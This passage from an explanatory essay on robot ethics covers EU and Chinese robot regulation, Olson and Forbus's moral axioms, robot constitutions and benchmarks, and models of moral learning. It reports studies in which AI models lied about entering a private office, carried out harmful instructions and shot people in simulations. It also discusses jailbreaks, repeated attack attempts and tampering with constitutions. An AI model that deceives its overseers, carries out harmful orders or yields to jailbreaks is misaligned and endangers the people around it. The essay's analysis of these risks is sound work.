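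Examining the training cases is a sound idea for a robot that learns in a laboratory, but a robot in a care home keeps learning after the panel has finished its work, and its most important lessons come from the night staff. Probation can also be cheated, as Volkswagen cheated emissions tests. A manufacturer that knows when the panel is watching can make the robot behave well until the panel stops.

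### The European rules

The European Union's main law on machine safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a section headed "Protection against corruption". Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also keep evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not.

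The Regulation also sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which keep changing through machine learning. They must not act beyond the task and space their makers have defined, and people must be able to correct them at any time. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components of this kind before they go on sale.

These requirements will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the Regulation will also apply. In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry associations urged the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, to match another EU law on digital products.

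In July 2026, the EU also changed how its AI Act applies to machines. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, will move into the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two overlapping laws. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to make the transfer. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that their effect will depend on details the Commission has yet to write.

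Few robots are likely to face the stricter requirements. According to the Department for the Economy, a machine's AI counts as high-risk only if it meets two conditions. The AI must perform a safety function or be able to endanger people if it failed, and the machine must already belong to a category that needs outside assessment. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient doesn't count. The British government expects relatively few products to qualify at present.

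The Regulation would help against somebody who hacked a robot to make it crush people, but it would do little about a robot with bad values. If the café's owner sets the robot waiter to refuse one ethnic group, nobody has tampered with it, because the owner is entitled to change its settings. The waiter stays within its task and its space, and it injures no one. European law forbids the café to turn people away because of their ethnic origin, whether a person or a robot takes the orders, but that law covers the café's conduct and doesn't require anyone to inspect what the robot has learned.

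### China's plans for humanoid robots

China published two sets of plans for robot ethics within three days. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes guidelines that the science ministry issued on 30 November. Under the guidelines, developers should make sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot, and that someone can step in, take control, or suspend or stop it. Robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should not manipulate their users' emotions or make them too dependent.

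On 2 December, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethics of humanoid robots, and invited comments from 3 to 9 December. The standard itself doesn't exist yet. The Xinhua report in Chinese lists what the ministry wants it to require:

- The robot continually reminds people that it is a robot while it is switched on.
- It limits emotional companionship and never encourages users to depend on it emotionally.
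- Users can switch off its emotional mode with one touch, and must confirm before any intimate physical contact.
- It encrypts biometric data and protects people automatically in private settings.
- It carries a unique code that nobody can alter.

Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the code is meant to let investigators trace an ethical incident to whoever is responsible. The ministry plans eight other mandatory standards for humanoids, including ones on cryptography and data recording.

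The rule on emotional dependence deals with the risk of a manufacturer exploiting vulnerable customers, which Vanderelst and Winfield thought no technical step could remove. A companion robot that can tell when a widow is lonely can use that understanding to comfort her or to make her feel guilty about cancelling her subscription. The draft lets the robot keep that understanding but forbids one profitable use of it and gives the widow a switch. Enforcement will be hard because inspectors would have to tell comfort from manipulation. Stan reports that UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, which all make humanoid robots, are helping to draft the standard. They know the technology well, but they have an interest in how strictly the standard defines dependence.

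The power to stop a robot is valuable, but anyone in the room can use it. A nurse in a decent care home could stop a robot that was about to give the wrong drug, but night staff who ignore difficult residents could use the same control to stop a robot from bringing a resident her painkiller.

### Values set in the open

Hackers and dishonest manufacturers hide what they do. Governments and companies also set machines' values openly, and many people think they should.

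China's 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The rules ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or promotes ethnic hatred. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination when they choose training data. A humanoid robot that talked to the public through a language model would presumably have to comply.

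In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neutrality means that developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

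The Chinese rules openly prescribe values and apply to any company that serves the Chinese public. The American order calls for neutrality and covers only what the federal government buys, though a company might change its model for everyone rather than maintain a separate version for one large customer.

Defenders of the Chinese rules can say that a government is responsible for public order, and that a machine talking to millions of people should respect the values of the country it works in. This is close to Malle's advice that a robot should learn the norms of its community. Critics reply that the ruling party decides what the values mean, and that this stops models from discussing subjects such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Defenders of the American order can say that taxpayers of every political view pay for federal software, so it shouldn't favour one side. Critics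 reply that calling diversity policies a dogma is itself a political judgment, so the order doesn't meet its own standard of neutrality.

One of the order's examples shows how the same change to a model can look like a correction or a corruption. The order criticizes a model that altered the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini produced pictures of this kind in early 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases where a range was plainly wrong.

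The company had been trying to correct the kind of stereotype that Hundt and colleagues found in their robot, which was less likely to pick a woman when asked for a doctor. The order's supporters saw the tuning as a corruption to be corrected by removing it. People who worry about stereotypes would say that removing it altogether would bring the stereotypes back. Delphi's makers could face the same dispute about its retraining. They thought they were removing prejudice, but somebody with different politics might say they were adding their own.

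Facts can settle part of this. The Founding Fathers were white men, so a picture that shows otherwise is inaccurate whatever the artist's motives. Soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and a machine that denied it would be wrong under any government. But no historical record can settle how often pictures of imaginary doctors should show women. Some people would copy the present proportion of women among doctors, some would show equal numbers of men and women, and others would leave it to the user. Each choice, including leaving the training data as it is, favours somebody's view of what the pictures are for.

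In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked popular models to describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. Models from makers in different regions differed in whom they described favourably. Models from different American companies also differed, particularly on progressive values, and a single model's assessments could change with the language of the question.

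The title slightly overstates the evidence. A company in Beijing and one in California train their models on different text, so the models could differ even if neither company tried to influence them. The effect of language supports this explanation, because it appeared between models made by the same company. Waight and colleagues also found that state media can influence models made in other countries. Still, the results show that a buyer who chooses a model also chooses a set of political leanings, whether or not anyone intended them.

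Cave and others, cited by Winfield and colleagues, warn that people could make ethical machines unethical and that ethical machines could marginalise other value systems. Measures against the first risk can increase the second. If a government requires every robot to carry the same approved values and prevents owners from changing them, hackers will find it hard to corrupt the robots, but a religious minority will also find it hard to get one that respects its customs.

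Openness helps somewhat. When companies publish the values they train into their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, customers can compare them and critics can object. Under the American order, too, an ideological judgment is more acceptable when the user can see it. But openness mainly protects people who can choose another machine. It does less for residents of a care home, who don't choose its robots, or for citizens, who can't opt out of a national standard.

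A government could also announce a cruel value openly. Suppose the café's town passes a law that robot waiters must refuse to serve the excluded group, while the national government orders them to serve everyone. Both publish their rules and say they are correcting the robot. A technician would make either change by overwriting one number and locking the file. The lock would protect whichever value was written last.

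## Fixed principles beneath the learned norms

Designers can reduce the risk of locking in the wrong values by fixing only a few. Olson and Forbus built a system with five fixed abstract principles, which they call moral axioms, and it learns everything else from people. Four of the axioms forbid harming an agent, treating people unfairly, hindering their freedom, and hindering their access to resources. The fifth is that one should help. Before the system adopts a norm that people have taught it, it checks the norm against the axioms. If they conflict, the axiom takes precedence, however many people have endorsed the norm.

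Malle's democratic robot learning also puts a few built-in norms beneath the learned ones, but Olson and Forbus worked out the logic in detail and tested it on a learner whose teachers were all wrong.

### Kicking a dog

The system stores each norm as a behaviour, a context and a verdict of obligatory, optional or impermissible. It learns ordinary norms from what people tell it, using belief intervals like the library robot's. It treats a norm as believed once the midpoint of the interval reaches 0.9, so the robot waiter's estimate after fifty customers would just qualify.

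An axiom has the same format, but it is so abstract that the system needs background facts to apply it. The system takes these from NextKB, a database of everyday concepts and how they relate. NextKB contains nearly a million facts, according to Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025).

Suppose somebody asks the system whether it is all right to kick a dog, and harming an agent is the only thing it holds to be forbidden. It works out the answer as follows:

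1. It sets up an imaginary scene containing one kick, one dog and one kicker.
2. It looks up what it knows about them. A dog is a kind of agent, and kicking an agent is a kind of harming.
3. It concludes that somebody in the scene is harming an agent.
4. It applies a rule called inheritance, which says that whatever is a case of something forbidden is itself forbidden. Kicking a dog is therefore impermissible.

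A verdict derived from an axiom counts as knowledge in Olson's sense, and the system acts on a mere belief only when it has no knowledge on the matter. If a thousand people say that kicking dogs is good, the system records that they think so but still classifies kicking them as impermissible.

Keeping the facts separate from the axioms also lets the system's verdicts change with the facts. Olson illustrates this with drunk driving. The system can derive that driving drunk is wrong from the fact that drunk drivers kill people. In a video game, the same act harms nobody, so the derivation fails, as it should, and the designer doesn't have to write an exception.

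### The inverted world

Olson and Forbus tested the system with an adapted version of the moral-conventional task, in which Turiel asked children whether pushing would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel based these questions on two features that philosophers had proposed as marks of a moral judgment: it applies to everyone in similar circumstances, and no institution can cancel it. He also asked children why an act was wrong. He expected them to mention harm, injustice or rights if they saw the act as a moral matter, and tradition, good order or the risk of punishment if they saw it as a matter of convention.

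Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of misdeeds from earlier studies of this kind. Without repeats, there were 34 moral cases, such as hitting people, and 75 conventional ones, such as eating with one's fingers. Instead of a permissive head teacher, they imagined a whole permissive society. They reversed the verdict on every case and trained the system on the result, which they called the Inverted World. People there say that one ought to hit others, talk back to one's teacher and eat with one's fingers.

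They then asked the system whether each act was permissible, and why. The right answer in the moral cases was the one from the ordinary world, but in the conventional cases it was the inverted one, since a newcomer should eat the way the locals do.

| Correct answers | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases based on a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral cases based on the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
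| All moral cases | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The zeros were inevitable in a system that bases its norms only on what it is told. The results with axioms are more informative. The axioms blocked every reversed prohibition and only one convention, the custom of talking back to teachers, which the system rejected because its database linked talking back to harm.

The system also gave the expected reason for 26 of its 28 correct moral verdicts. The other two reasons were understandable. For example, it objected to coercing someone with a gun because of the harm rather than the lost freedom. When Olson and Forbus trained both versions on the ordinary world, each got every verdict right, so nobody could have told from those verdicts which version was safe.

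The perfect score on prohibitions shows that the logic works when given suitable facts, but it gives little evidence about whether these are the right axioms. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral, Olson and Forbus relabelled it to fit their axioms. They also added concepts by hand when an axiom needed one that the database lacked.

The Inverted World was also a limited test, because its inhabitants lied about what people should do but never about what happens when they do it. A cleverer teacher would say that kicking doesn't hurt dogs, without disputing the axiom. If the system accepted this, it could no longer derive that kicking is harmful and would fall back on the learned belief. The night staff could get around Malle's built-in norms in the same way. A designer could stop the robot from learning such facts from people, but Olson and Forbus want it to keep learning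 what counts as harm.

### Why a duty to help is harder

The system got six moral cases wrong, and all six depended on the duty to help. For example, it could not reject the statement that one should not help an injured person.

A prohibition covers every case, so a rule against harming anyone forbids kicking this dog and slapping that child. But a robot can fulfil a duty to help by helping just one person. If it carries a man's shopping, it has helped, even if it walked past a woman lying on the floor. Prohibitions therefore pass from the general to the specific, while duties pass from the specific to the general. The system can infer a duty to donate to something from a duty to donate to the food bank, but it can't infer a duty to help this woman from a general duty to help.

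Olson and Forbus connect this with Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as not lying, specifies exactly what to do. An imperfect duty, such as helping others, leaves people to judge when to help and how much.

Reasoning from duties also leads to an old puzzle. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then careless use of the inheritance rule implies that Smith ought to have been robbed. Olson and Forbus avoid this by storing the robbery as context and only the helping as a duty.

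They suggest two ways to strengthen the duty to help, but have tested neither. One is to make the duty more specific, for instance by requiring a donation once a year. The other is to treat failing to help as breaking a prohibition, so that a robot that refuses to share counts as hindering somebody's freedom.

The robot waiter would need neither of these. Turning customers away because of their ethnic group is unfair and hinders their access to food, so two prohibitions would block the custom as long as the database contained the right links. The care robot's case is harder. The night staff don't hit anyone, but they ignore a woman who asks for help, and the system is worst at rejecting that kind of norm. An engineer could class withholding her painkiller as hindering access to a resource. But a robot that brings one resident her tea first also keeps another resident waiting, so the engineer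 would have to write the axiom in a way that distinguishes the two cases.

### The surgeon, the soul and the list of harms

A surgeon has a duty to cure a patient, which often requires cutting the patient open. The inheritance rule then gives the surgeon a duty to cause harm, which the first axiom forbids. Olson and Forbus welcome the contradiction because it lets the system detect a moral dilemma. They suggest settling urgent cases by comparing degrees of harm. Over time, people can remove some dilemmas by improving the world, as they did by inventing anaesthetics.

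Most operations on willing patients aren't dilemmas, though, and a system that reports one for every operation won't be much use in a hospital. In his dissertation, Olson considers a more modest role for the axioms, in which they would provide reasons for and against an act and a human would make the final judgment. That would solve the problem with the surgeon, but the system would again depend on a human supervisor, who can't help a robot that has to decide before anyone can answer.

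The system also depends on someone having listed what counts as harm and who can be harmed. It protects the dog only because the database classes dogs as agents. If the database had classed only people as agents, kicking dogs would have been a matter of local custom. A database compiled in Tinghsien in 1889 would probably have listed footbinding under beauty or marriage, so an axiom against harm would not have protected girls from it. Olson recognises that deciding what constitutes harm takes a great deal of experience of the world.

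Experience can't settle some disputes about harm. Olson and Forbus want their system to disagree with Brahmans who think it is morally wrong to eat chicken after a funeral because this harms a soul in the afterlife, though the system could still adopt the rule as a convention. Both sides believe that causing harm is wrong, but they disagree about whether there is a soul to be harmed, so whoever fills in the database has to take a side in a religious dispute.

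One objection is that the axioms also come from people. Olson's earlier answer was to keep the axioms very abstract. In the dissertation he adds that the people who write them should work behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, choosing principles as if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. He thinks this may parry the objection, but writes of those who raise it, "I am not sure I have disarmed them".

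The veil would help with the café. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a regular customer or one of the people turned away would be unlikely to approve of the custom. It is less useful for the dog, because the people behind the veil would first have to decide whether the positions they might occupy include a dog's.

### Does the line exist?

Turiel's stories were mostly about schools and playgrounds. In 2007, the philosophers Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich and their colleagues asked adults about less familiar kinds of harm. In one story, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. Far more people accepted the whipping when the story was set three hundred years ago, when the practice was common, than when it was set in the present. The act does the same harm in both cases, but many people judged it by the practice of the time, which in Turiel's scheme is the mark of a convention.

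Stich (2018), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, goes further and argues that philosophers and psychologists have failed to separate moral judgments from other judgments about what people should do. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, also doubts that the distinction picks out anything important.

This criticism is less damaging to the axioms than it seems, because it concerns how people sort norms, whereas Olson and Forbus define a moral norm as one that follows from a principle independent of local practice. If people excuse a whipping that took place in 1700, that doesn't show it was harmless, and a machine that condemned it would have applied its axiom correctly. The system needs only a way to tell whether an act falls under one of five principles, not a general theory of the moral domain.

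The criticism weakens the evidence from the inverted world. Olson and Forbus took their test cases from psychologists' lists of clear examples. If those lists had included the whipping of sailors, there would have been no agreed answers to score the system against.

### Constitutions for robots

Engineers don't have to build a database by hand to supply a foundation model with facts such as that boiling water scalds. They can therefore write the fixed principles in ordinary language, as a constitution, and have the model check each instruction or plan against them.

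*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced a way to produce such constitutions and a benchmark, ASIMOV, for testing them. ASIMOV contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, based on real scenes and hospital injury reports.

The researchers had a model draft the rules from examples. It wrote rules for individual situations, merged them into a shorter list, and then amended rules that were too crude. Suppose the model reads that a man slipped on a wet kitchen floor and writes, "Never put water on the floor." This rule would stop a robot from mopping, so an amended version might let the robot use water for cleaning if it keeps people away until the floor is dry.

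The researchers measured how often the model's verdicts were the desired ones, both normally and in a mode that flipped the model's values.

| | Normal | Values flipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal mode, the constitution added only 4 percentage points, because its rules mostly repeated what the model had already learned. It added 47 when the model's values were flipped. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers worded the question differently when there was no constitution. Olson and Forbus's axioms showed the same pattern, making a large difference to the verdicts when the teachers were bad and none when they were good.

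The generated constitutions also did better than human-written ones, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. One likely reason is that hospital reports contain accidents that a person drafting rules would never think of. But a constitution based on injuries may include few rules against unfairness. The woman whom the café turned away didn't go to hospital, and neither did the resident whose pain the staff ignored, so hospital reports wouldn't include what happened to them.

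The researchers value constitutions because people can read and change them, but they acknowledge that no constitution is perfect and that somebody could tamper with one. Because the rules are in plain English, an attacker with access to the text could change them even more easily than a program, where the attacker would have to find the right minus sign.

An attacker who can't edit the text can try to talk the model out of following it. People call this a jailbreak. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, to test how well robots' models resist it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a resistance rate of 99.5% for the company's Gemini 4 Argon. That is very good against a single attempt. If each new attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, though, someone who made 200 of them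 would succeed at least once with a probability of 63%:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

A robot that reported repeated attempts to its owner could stop such an attacker long before the two-hundredth, unless the attacker was the owner.

### Principles trained into the model

Engineers can give a robot's model a constitution as text to consult while it works, or use one earlier to train the model. Anthropic trains with *Claude’s Constitution*, a freely reusable document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, so all the company's other guidance should be consistent with it. The company acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

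Training makes the principles harder to remove, since there is no line for an attacker to delete, but it doesn't guarantee their priority. In Olson and Forbus's system, an axiom overrides testimony every time it applies. In a trained model, a principle is a strong tendency, and Wang and colleagues showed that training a model on a few thousand bad answers about cars could change its tendencies. The logical system never abandons an axiom but often fails to detect that one applies, whereas the model detects harm in almost any written description but may not act on it.

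Even recognition becomes less reliable in a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the scenarios in text, but they did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs.

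A model that hasn't noticed the toddler, like the logical system with a missing database entry, may hold the right principle but have no reason to apply it. Missing information is a weaker excuse for Claude Fable 5.1, which denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't show how often a robot would behave this way in ordinary use.

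Models can also carry out plainly harmful orders. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes RoboHarm, a test on real two-armed robots by the evaluator Robocurve. Robocurve gave each of three models five harmful instructions 20 times. The instructions included pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, mixing bleach with ammonia (which gives off a toxic gas), and stabbing "the thing that is not bread" (a baby doll). GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of its trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. The testers didn't use jailbreaks, according to Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026).

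The doll is a weak example, since stabbing one hurts nobody and a model may have recognized it as a doll, but the gas would be dangerous whatever the model thought. The refusals also don't fit a consistently applied principle against harm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Fable 5.1 refused 20 times in all, so it must have refused that task every time and never refused any of the others.

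Newer models did better in a simulation that Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) describe in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*. Each model steered a delivery robot that carried a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then continued its delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. As in the surgeon's case, the duty to help one person conflicts with the prohibition on harming another. Most people would condemn shooting the protester, but they would disagree about shooting the attacker. A list of axioms without an order of priority doesn't resolve this conflict, which many engineers would avoid by not giving a delivery robot a gun.

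### Checks outside the model

If a model can't reliably apply its own principles, engineers can add a separate check. In *LEASH*, Huang (2026) first tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with physical robots. The tasks covered several kinds of danger, including orders the robot should refuse, hazards that appear while it works, and planted instructions. The models generally caused harm at high rates. Argon resists jailbreaks, but that is evidently only part of what a safe robot needs.

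Huang then added three gates, run by a separate decision model. One reviews the task before the robot starts, another reviews each action, and the last reviews any step the robot can't undo. The gates and the model that plans the robot's actions all follow the same written safety policy. This reduced harm for all six models and took little extra time, and the robots could still do most of their work.

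The gates resemble Arkin's governor, which checked each action against fixed constraints, but they can assess camera images and don't need a table of permitted damage. They can still fail in the same ways as the planner. If the policy omits a kind of harm, no gate will check for it, and the second model may misread the same scene as the first.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* therefore argues for protections that don't depend on any model being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These are also fixed principles, built into the machinery. The zones suit a factory better than a care home, where a robot can't help a woman out of the bath without entering the zone around her.

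Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, describe how far current robots still are from that bath. Most working robots are industrial machines that repeat one task, and about 5 million are in use. Manufacturers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and are forecast to ship about 82,000 in 2026. The more versatile robots are still glitchy. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life within five to ten years.

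For now, reliability is the more basic problem. Rachman and his co-authors calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, will make 100 mistakes a day. Many would be harmless, but a fixed principle against harm can't prevent a robot from accidentally dropping a cup of hot coffee while handing it to someone.

Their essay opens in a care home in 2036, where a resident asks a robot to run her a bath, "nice and toasty". A fixed limit works very well for the water temperature. The robot can learn how warm she likes her bath, and an engineer can set a maximum temperature in the tap that no resident, nurse or hacker can get the robot to exceed. But that limit doesn't help the robot judge whether she wants it to stay in the room while she undresses.

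## Whether a machine could see that a norm it was taught is wrong

Fixed principles protect people from evils that the people who wrote them recognise. An engineer can cap the temperature of a bath, for example, because everybody knows that scalding water hurts. But if slaveholders had built Olson and Forbus's system and left slaves off its list of agents, the robot would have helped to catch runaways without breaking its axiom against harm. To refuse, it would have had to find a wrong that its makers and teachers had overlooked and that was missing from its database.

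Don Howard knows of no reason in principle why a machine couldn't recognize that a norm it was taught is wrong. A reader of his essay on Big Questions Online asked what would happen if an artificial morality surpassed human morality. Howard replied that most people once wrongly thought slavery natural and justified, and that people may make similar moral progress again. He suggests that people might gain moral insights from their machines, as parents sometimes do from their grown-up children.

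This shows only that nobody has ruled the idea out. Another reader, Chen Sun, thought a machine could follow moral rules better than people do, but didn't know how it could go beyond them. Grown children can teach their parents partly because they have also learned from other people. A robot that learned only from its makers would need a way to find fault with what they taught it.

### Reasons that hold for everyone

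John Hooker, one of Kim's co-authors on the gap between "is" and "ought", thinks reason supplies the method. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, first distinguishes behaviour from action. A mosquito's bite has only a chemical and biological explanation. When a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed, its circuits also explain what it did, but the robot may be able to give a reason, such as that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water. If it can routinely give such reasons when asked, people can reasonably treat it as an agent, whether or not it feels anything.

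Hooker then argues that an agent's reasons must be coherent, and that a reason which justifies an act for one agent justifies it for anyone in the same position. He applies this to lying:

1. I lie because it is convenient to deceive somebody.
2. If that reason justifies my lie, it justifies the same lie by everyone who has the same reason.
3. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies.
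4. My lie would then deceive nobody, so my reason for telling it would no longer support it.

Lying to the authorities about where a refugee is hiding passes the test, because even if the authorities stopped believing such lies, they still wouldn't learn where the refugee was. Hooker uses a similar argument to derive a duty to respect the autonomy of other agents. Since incoherent reasons can't explain behaviour, he concludes that unethical behaviour isn't action at all, and that a truly autonomous machine is therefore ethical.

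This would give the slaveholders' robot an advantage over one with a fixed list of agents. Slaves could explain their decisions as well as anyone, so the robot could discover by talking to them that they were agents, even if its database didn't list them as such. It could then work out that slavery overrides nearly all their decisions.

The café is a harder case. Its owner turns people away because doing so pleases his customers. If every owner with such customers did the same, the customers would still be pleased, so his reason passes the test. It also isn't obvious that he violates anyone's autonomy. Hooker treats decisions as conditional, so pulling someone out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed doesn't override her decision, which was to cross if no car was coming. The owner could likewise claim that the woman had decided to eat at the café if it would serve her. Hooker also thinks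 that anyone who values happiness for its own sake must value other people's, which counts in her favour, but the robot would then have to weigh her distress against the pleasure of nine customers. Hooker could probably find a good argument against the custom, but a robot using his principles might accept a bad argument for it.

Hooker's conclusion also depends on his definition of autonomy. Under that definition, a robot that does wrong wasn't acting autonomously, so it isn't a counterexample. This means engineers can't use the definition to predict whether the robot they have built will behave well. Hooker accepts that some machines will turn out to be "clever scoundrels" and wants safeguards against them. He suggests training a neural network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then testing those reasons. But a concocted reason could pass every test without having influenced what the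 robot did.

### Learning from a friendship

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, rely more on affection than on logic. They model how a child might learn how much the welfare of different people matters, and they suggest that engineers could build machines that learn the same way. The learner goes through four steps:

1. It represents a moral theory as a set of weights on six principles. These are concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for people who return one's favours, for a wider circle of cooperative people, and for everyone.
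2. It watches people choose, for example whether to give up something small so that somebody else can gain more, and infers the weights behind their choices. It assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so it needs few examples of each person.
3. It moves its own weights towards those of the people it values, starting with its caregiver. If the caregiver cares about the neighbours, the learner comes to value the neighbours and learns from them too.
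4. It forms attachments that its principles don't explain, and revises the principles to fit them better.

The third step can only spread and blend values that somebody already holds. The fourth can produce new ones. The value the learner places on a person is the strength of its attachment to them plus the weights of all the principles that cover them. It then looks for new weights that minimise the mismatch:

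mismatch = sum over all people of (current value − value under the new principles)²

In a simplified, invented example, a learner puts a weight of 0.6 on its own group and 0.1 on everyone. It then forms an attachment, weighted 0.5, to a cook from another group.

| Person | Value under old principles | Value with the attachment | Value under revised principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour from its own group | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
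| The cook | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Stranger from the cook's group | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The best fit gives a weight of 0.35 to the learner's own group and 0.35 to everyone, which cuts the mismatch from 0.25 to 0.125. The learner now gives the stranger more than three times as much weight as before, because of a friendship that did not involve her.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 such learners in two groups. At first the learners cared mainly about their kin and their own group. When 25% of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, impartial values dominated after three generations. With 5%, very little changed. When the learners became attached mostly to people they already dealt with, the shift to impartial values took about ten generations, even at 25%. Without the fourth step, values hardly changed, however many attachments formed. Once a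 society had become impartial, new friendships within each group did not reverse the change.

These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not direct evidence of how real societies changed. But they suggest that a custom like the café's might last because it keeps the two groups from meeting. A robot waiter that turned people away at the door would have little chance to grow fond of them.

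The learner in the model also gets a lot of help. Concern for everyone was on the list of principles from the start, so the learner only had to give it more weight. Slaveholders might have left that principle out, or defined "everyone" to exclude slaves. The researchers also set the attachments by hand instead of modeling how they form. An engineer who built such a robot would have to decide whom it could become attached to, which would limit the wrongs it could discover.

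### Consistency in the wrong direction

A learner can also become consistent by giving up the better of two conflicting beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a homophobic father who learns that his child is gay. He may come to care more about people outside his group. But the researchers acknowledge that he might instead love his child less, or redefine his group to include his child.

In the example of the cook, revising the principles only halves the mismatch, while ending the friendship would remove it entirely. A robot built only to maximize consistency would therefore end the friendship. The model avoids this because it holds attachments fixed and lets only the principles change. In effect, its designers have judged that affection is a better guide than inherited principles.

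That judgment would have helped Huck Finn, but hatred is also a feeling. In the model, a learner who comes to hate one person can end up caring less about whole groups, and the researchers suggest this may happen to victims of crime. A care robot might generalise in the same way after a confused resident repeatedly hit it. Its designers could prevent this by letting it learn from affection and not from hostility, but they would again be relying on a fixed principle of their own.

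### Testing for moral discovery

Today's language models readily condemn slavery, but so does much of their training text. To find out whether a model can reason its way to a moral conclusion or only repeats familiar verdicts, researchers need a wrong that they can recognise but that the model's sources accepted. A persuasive explanation from the model isn't enough to show that it reasoned. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that models can produce plausible explanations of values without understanding them.

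Models trained on historical text partly get around this problem. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and fine-tuned two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st to stand in for the people of that time. A second system, the learner, moves through the centuries. In one task it has to keep up with changing values, and in another it has to anticipate later ones. In a third, it also influences the simulated people, and the researchers check whether those people's values end up closer to those of later centuries or further away.

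One way to anticipate values is to continue the latest trend in a straight line, but this did not consistently beat keeping up with each century's values. With one training method it scored 29.5 on the prediction task, against 23.3 for the best version that only kept up, but with another it scored 30.1 against 31.7. The researchers call these results exploratory and say that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited degree. The models also started from Llama 3, whose training data already covered the modern world, and nearly all the historical text is in English.

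Footbinding in Tinghsien shows how badly a straight line can fail. Continuing the fall from 99% of women in 1889 to 94% in 1899 gives:

1909: 94 − 5 = 89%

1919: 89 − 5 = 84%

The actual figure for 1919 was zero. A robot using this method would have detected that the custom was weakening but would have predicted that most families would continue it.

Even a perfect forecast of people's future moral beliefs would not show a robot that a norm is wrong. ProgressGym measures progress by closeness to what people later came to believe and, by design, assumes nothing about which direction is better. In a country that was becoming crueller, the same method would teach a robot to become cruel before the people around it did. To see in 1889 that footbinding was evil, a robot would have needed to give weight to the girls' pain, which was as real then as it was thirty years later.

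### Hearing one's own opinions back

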